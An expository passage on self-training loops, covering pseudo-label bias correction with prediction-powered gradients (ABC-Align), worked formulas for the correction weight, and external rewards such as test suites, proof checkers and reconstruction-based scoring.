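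Filtering didn't help much. The smaller model generated three times as much text as needed, and each filter kept the third that was most predictable to that model, least predictable or in between. After one round, the average scores for these three filters were 59.8, 59.5 and 59.9, so the best one only prevented a decline.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because people built information into the process through prompts, tasks and filters. Their experiment shows that the simplest loop doesn't improve these models. It doesn't test which kinds of outside information would change that, or measure whether the generated texts became shorter.

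### Measuring the labeller's bias

A small set of trusted labels can dilute the pseudo-labels and also help estimate the labeller's bias. If the labeller labels the same examples, the difference between its labels and the trusted ones is an estimate of that bias.

Suppose human transcripts of 100 recordings average ten words, and a recogniser's transcripts of the same recordings average nine. On 10,000 other recordings, the recogniser's transcripts average 9.2 words. Adding this one-word difference gives a corrected estimate of 10.2 words for the larger set.

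*Prediction-powered* methods apply this idea to training. They correct the gradient, the direction in which an example moves the model's weights, and not the labels themselves. Let $g_n$ be the average gradient from the trusted labels, $g_n^f$ the one from pseudo-labels for the same examples, and $g_N^f$ the one from pseudo-labels for the many other examples. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine them as

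$$\hat{g} = g_n^f + a\,(g_n - g_n^f) + b\,(g_N^f - g_n^f)$$

The first bracket estimates the labeller's bias. The second is zero on average and uses the extra examples to reduce noise. Earlier methods set $a$ to 1, which removes the bias on average. But with few trusted labels, the estimate of the bias is noisy, and adding more pseudo-labels can't remove that noise.

ABC-Align therefore allows $a$ to be less than 1. If $B$ is the labeller's bias, this leaves $(1-a)B$ uncorrected. With $n$ trusted labels and unlimited pseudo-labels, the best compromise is

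$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $S$ is the variation in the trusted gradients that the pseudo-labels don't predict. In the word-count example, $B$ is one word. If $S$ were 25, then 100 trusted transcripts would justify correcting 80% of the bias, and 25 transcripts would justify correcting half. Training estimates the quantities it needs from each batch and adjusts $a$ and $b$ as it goes.

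Frankel and colleagues tested this on preference judgements and mathematics problems, with models of up to three billion parameters. They report better results than earlier methods of this kind when human labels were scarce. One of their motivations is that language-model judges are known to prefer long answers, a consistent error that comparison with human judgements can reveal.

The theory treats the labeller as fixed, so if the student becomes the next labeller in a self-training loop, its bias has to be measured again. Any bias left uncorrected may be harmless in one training run but can still compound over many. The trusted examples also have to resemble the others. USR's labelled recordings were much shorter than many of its unlabelled ones, so a comparison on them could have missed truncation that occurs only in long recordings.

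### Checks outside the model

In some tasks, a program can check an answer without a human label. It can run a model's code on tests or compare a calculated result with a known value. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. A model can raise a reward based on its own probabilities or votes just by becoming more confident, but confidence alone can't make an answer pass these checks.

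He and colleagues call these *external rewards*. They argue that such rewards can keep working where internal ones collapse, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to multiply them. In their tests of *self-verification*, which uses this difference, models kept improving and did not collapse as they had with internal rewards. He and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

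A correctness check affects output length only through the rates at which short and long outputs pass. If the loop keeps every output that passes, $r$ for short outputs is their pass rate divided by the pass rate of long outputs, as with a confidence filter.

A program that stops halfway normally fails its tests, so for truncated code $r$ is close to 0 and the bias disappears. A proof with ten unnecessary steps is still valid, so for padding $r$ can be exactly 1, and the check neither increases nor reduces the padding. Length then depends on any other preference in the loop. If the system keeps only the most probable correct solution, short solutions may become more common. If it cuts off every output at 4,000 tokens, longer solutions fail more often, and $r$ for short ones rises above 1 even though the check itself does not favor them.

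Nor does passing the check make an output a good lesson, as Kim and colleagues found with short, correct solutions.

Speech has no equivalent of a proof checker, but He and colleagues describe a method called DuPO whose external reward comes close to what local prior matching lacked. The model has to recover the original input from its own output, and the reward is the quality of the reconstruction. For transcription, the model would have to predict the recording from the transcript. A transcript that omits the second half of the words gives no information about that half of the recording, so it would score badly. How well a transcript predicts the recording is the factor $p(x \mid y)$ in Bayes' rule, which Hsu and colleagues had assumed to be equal for every transcript in the beam.
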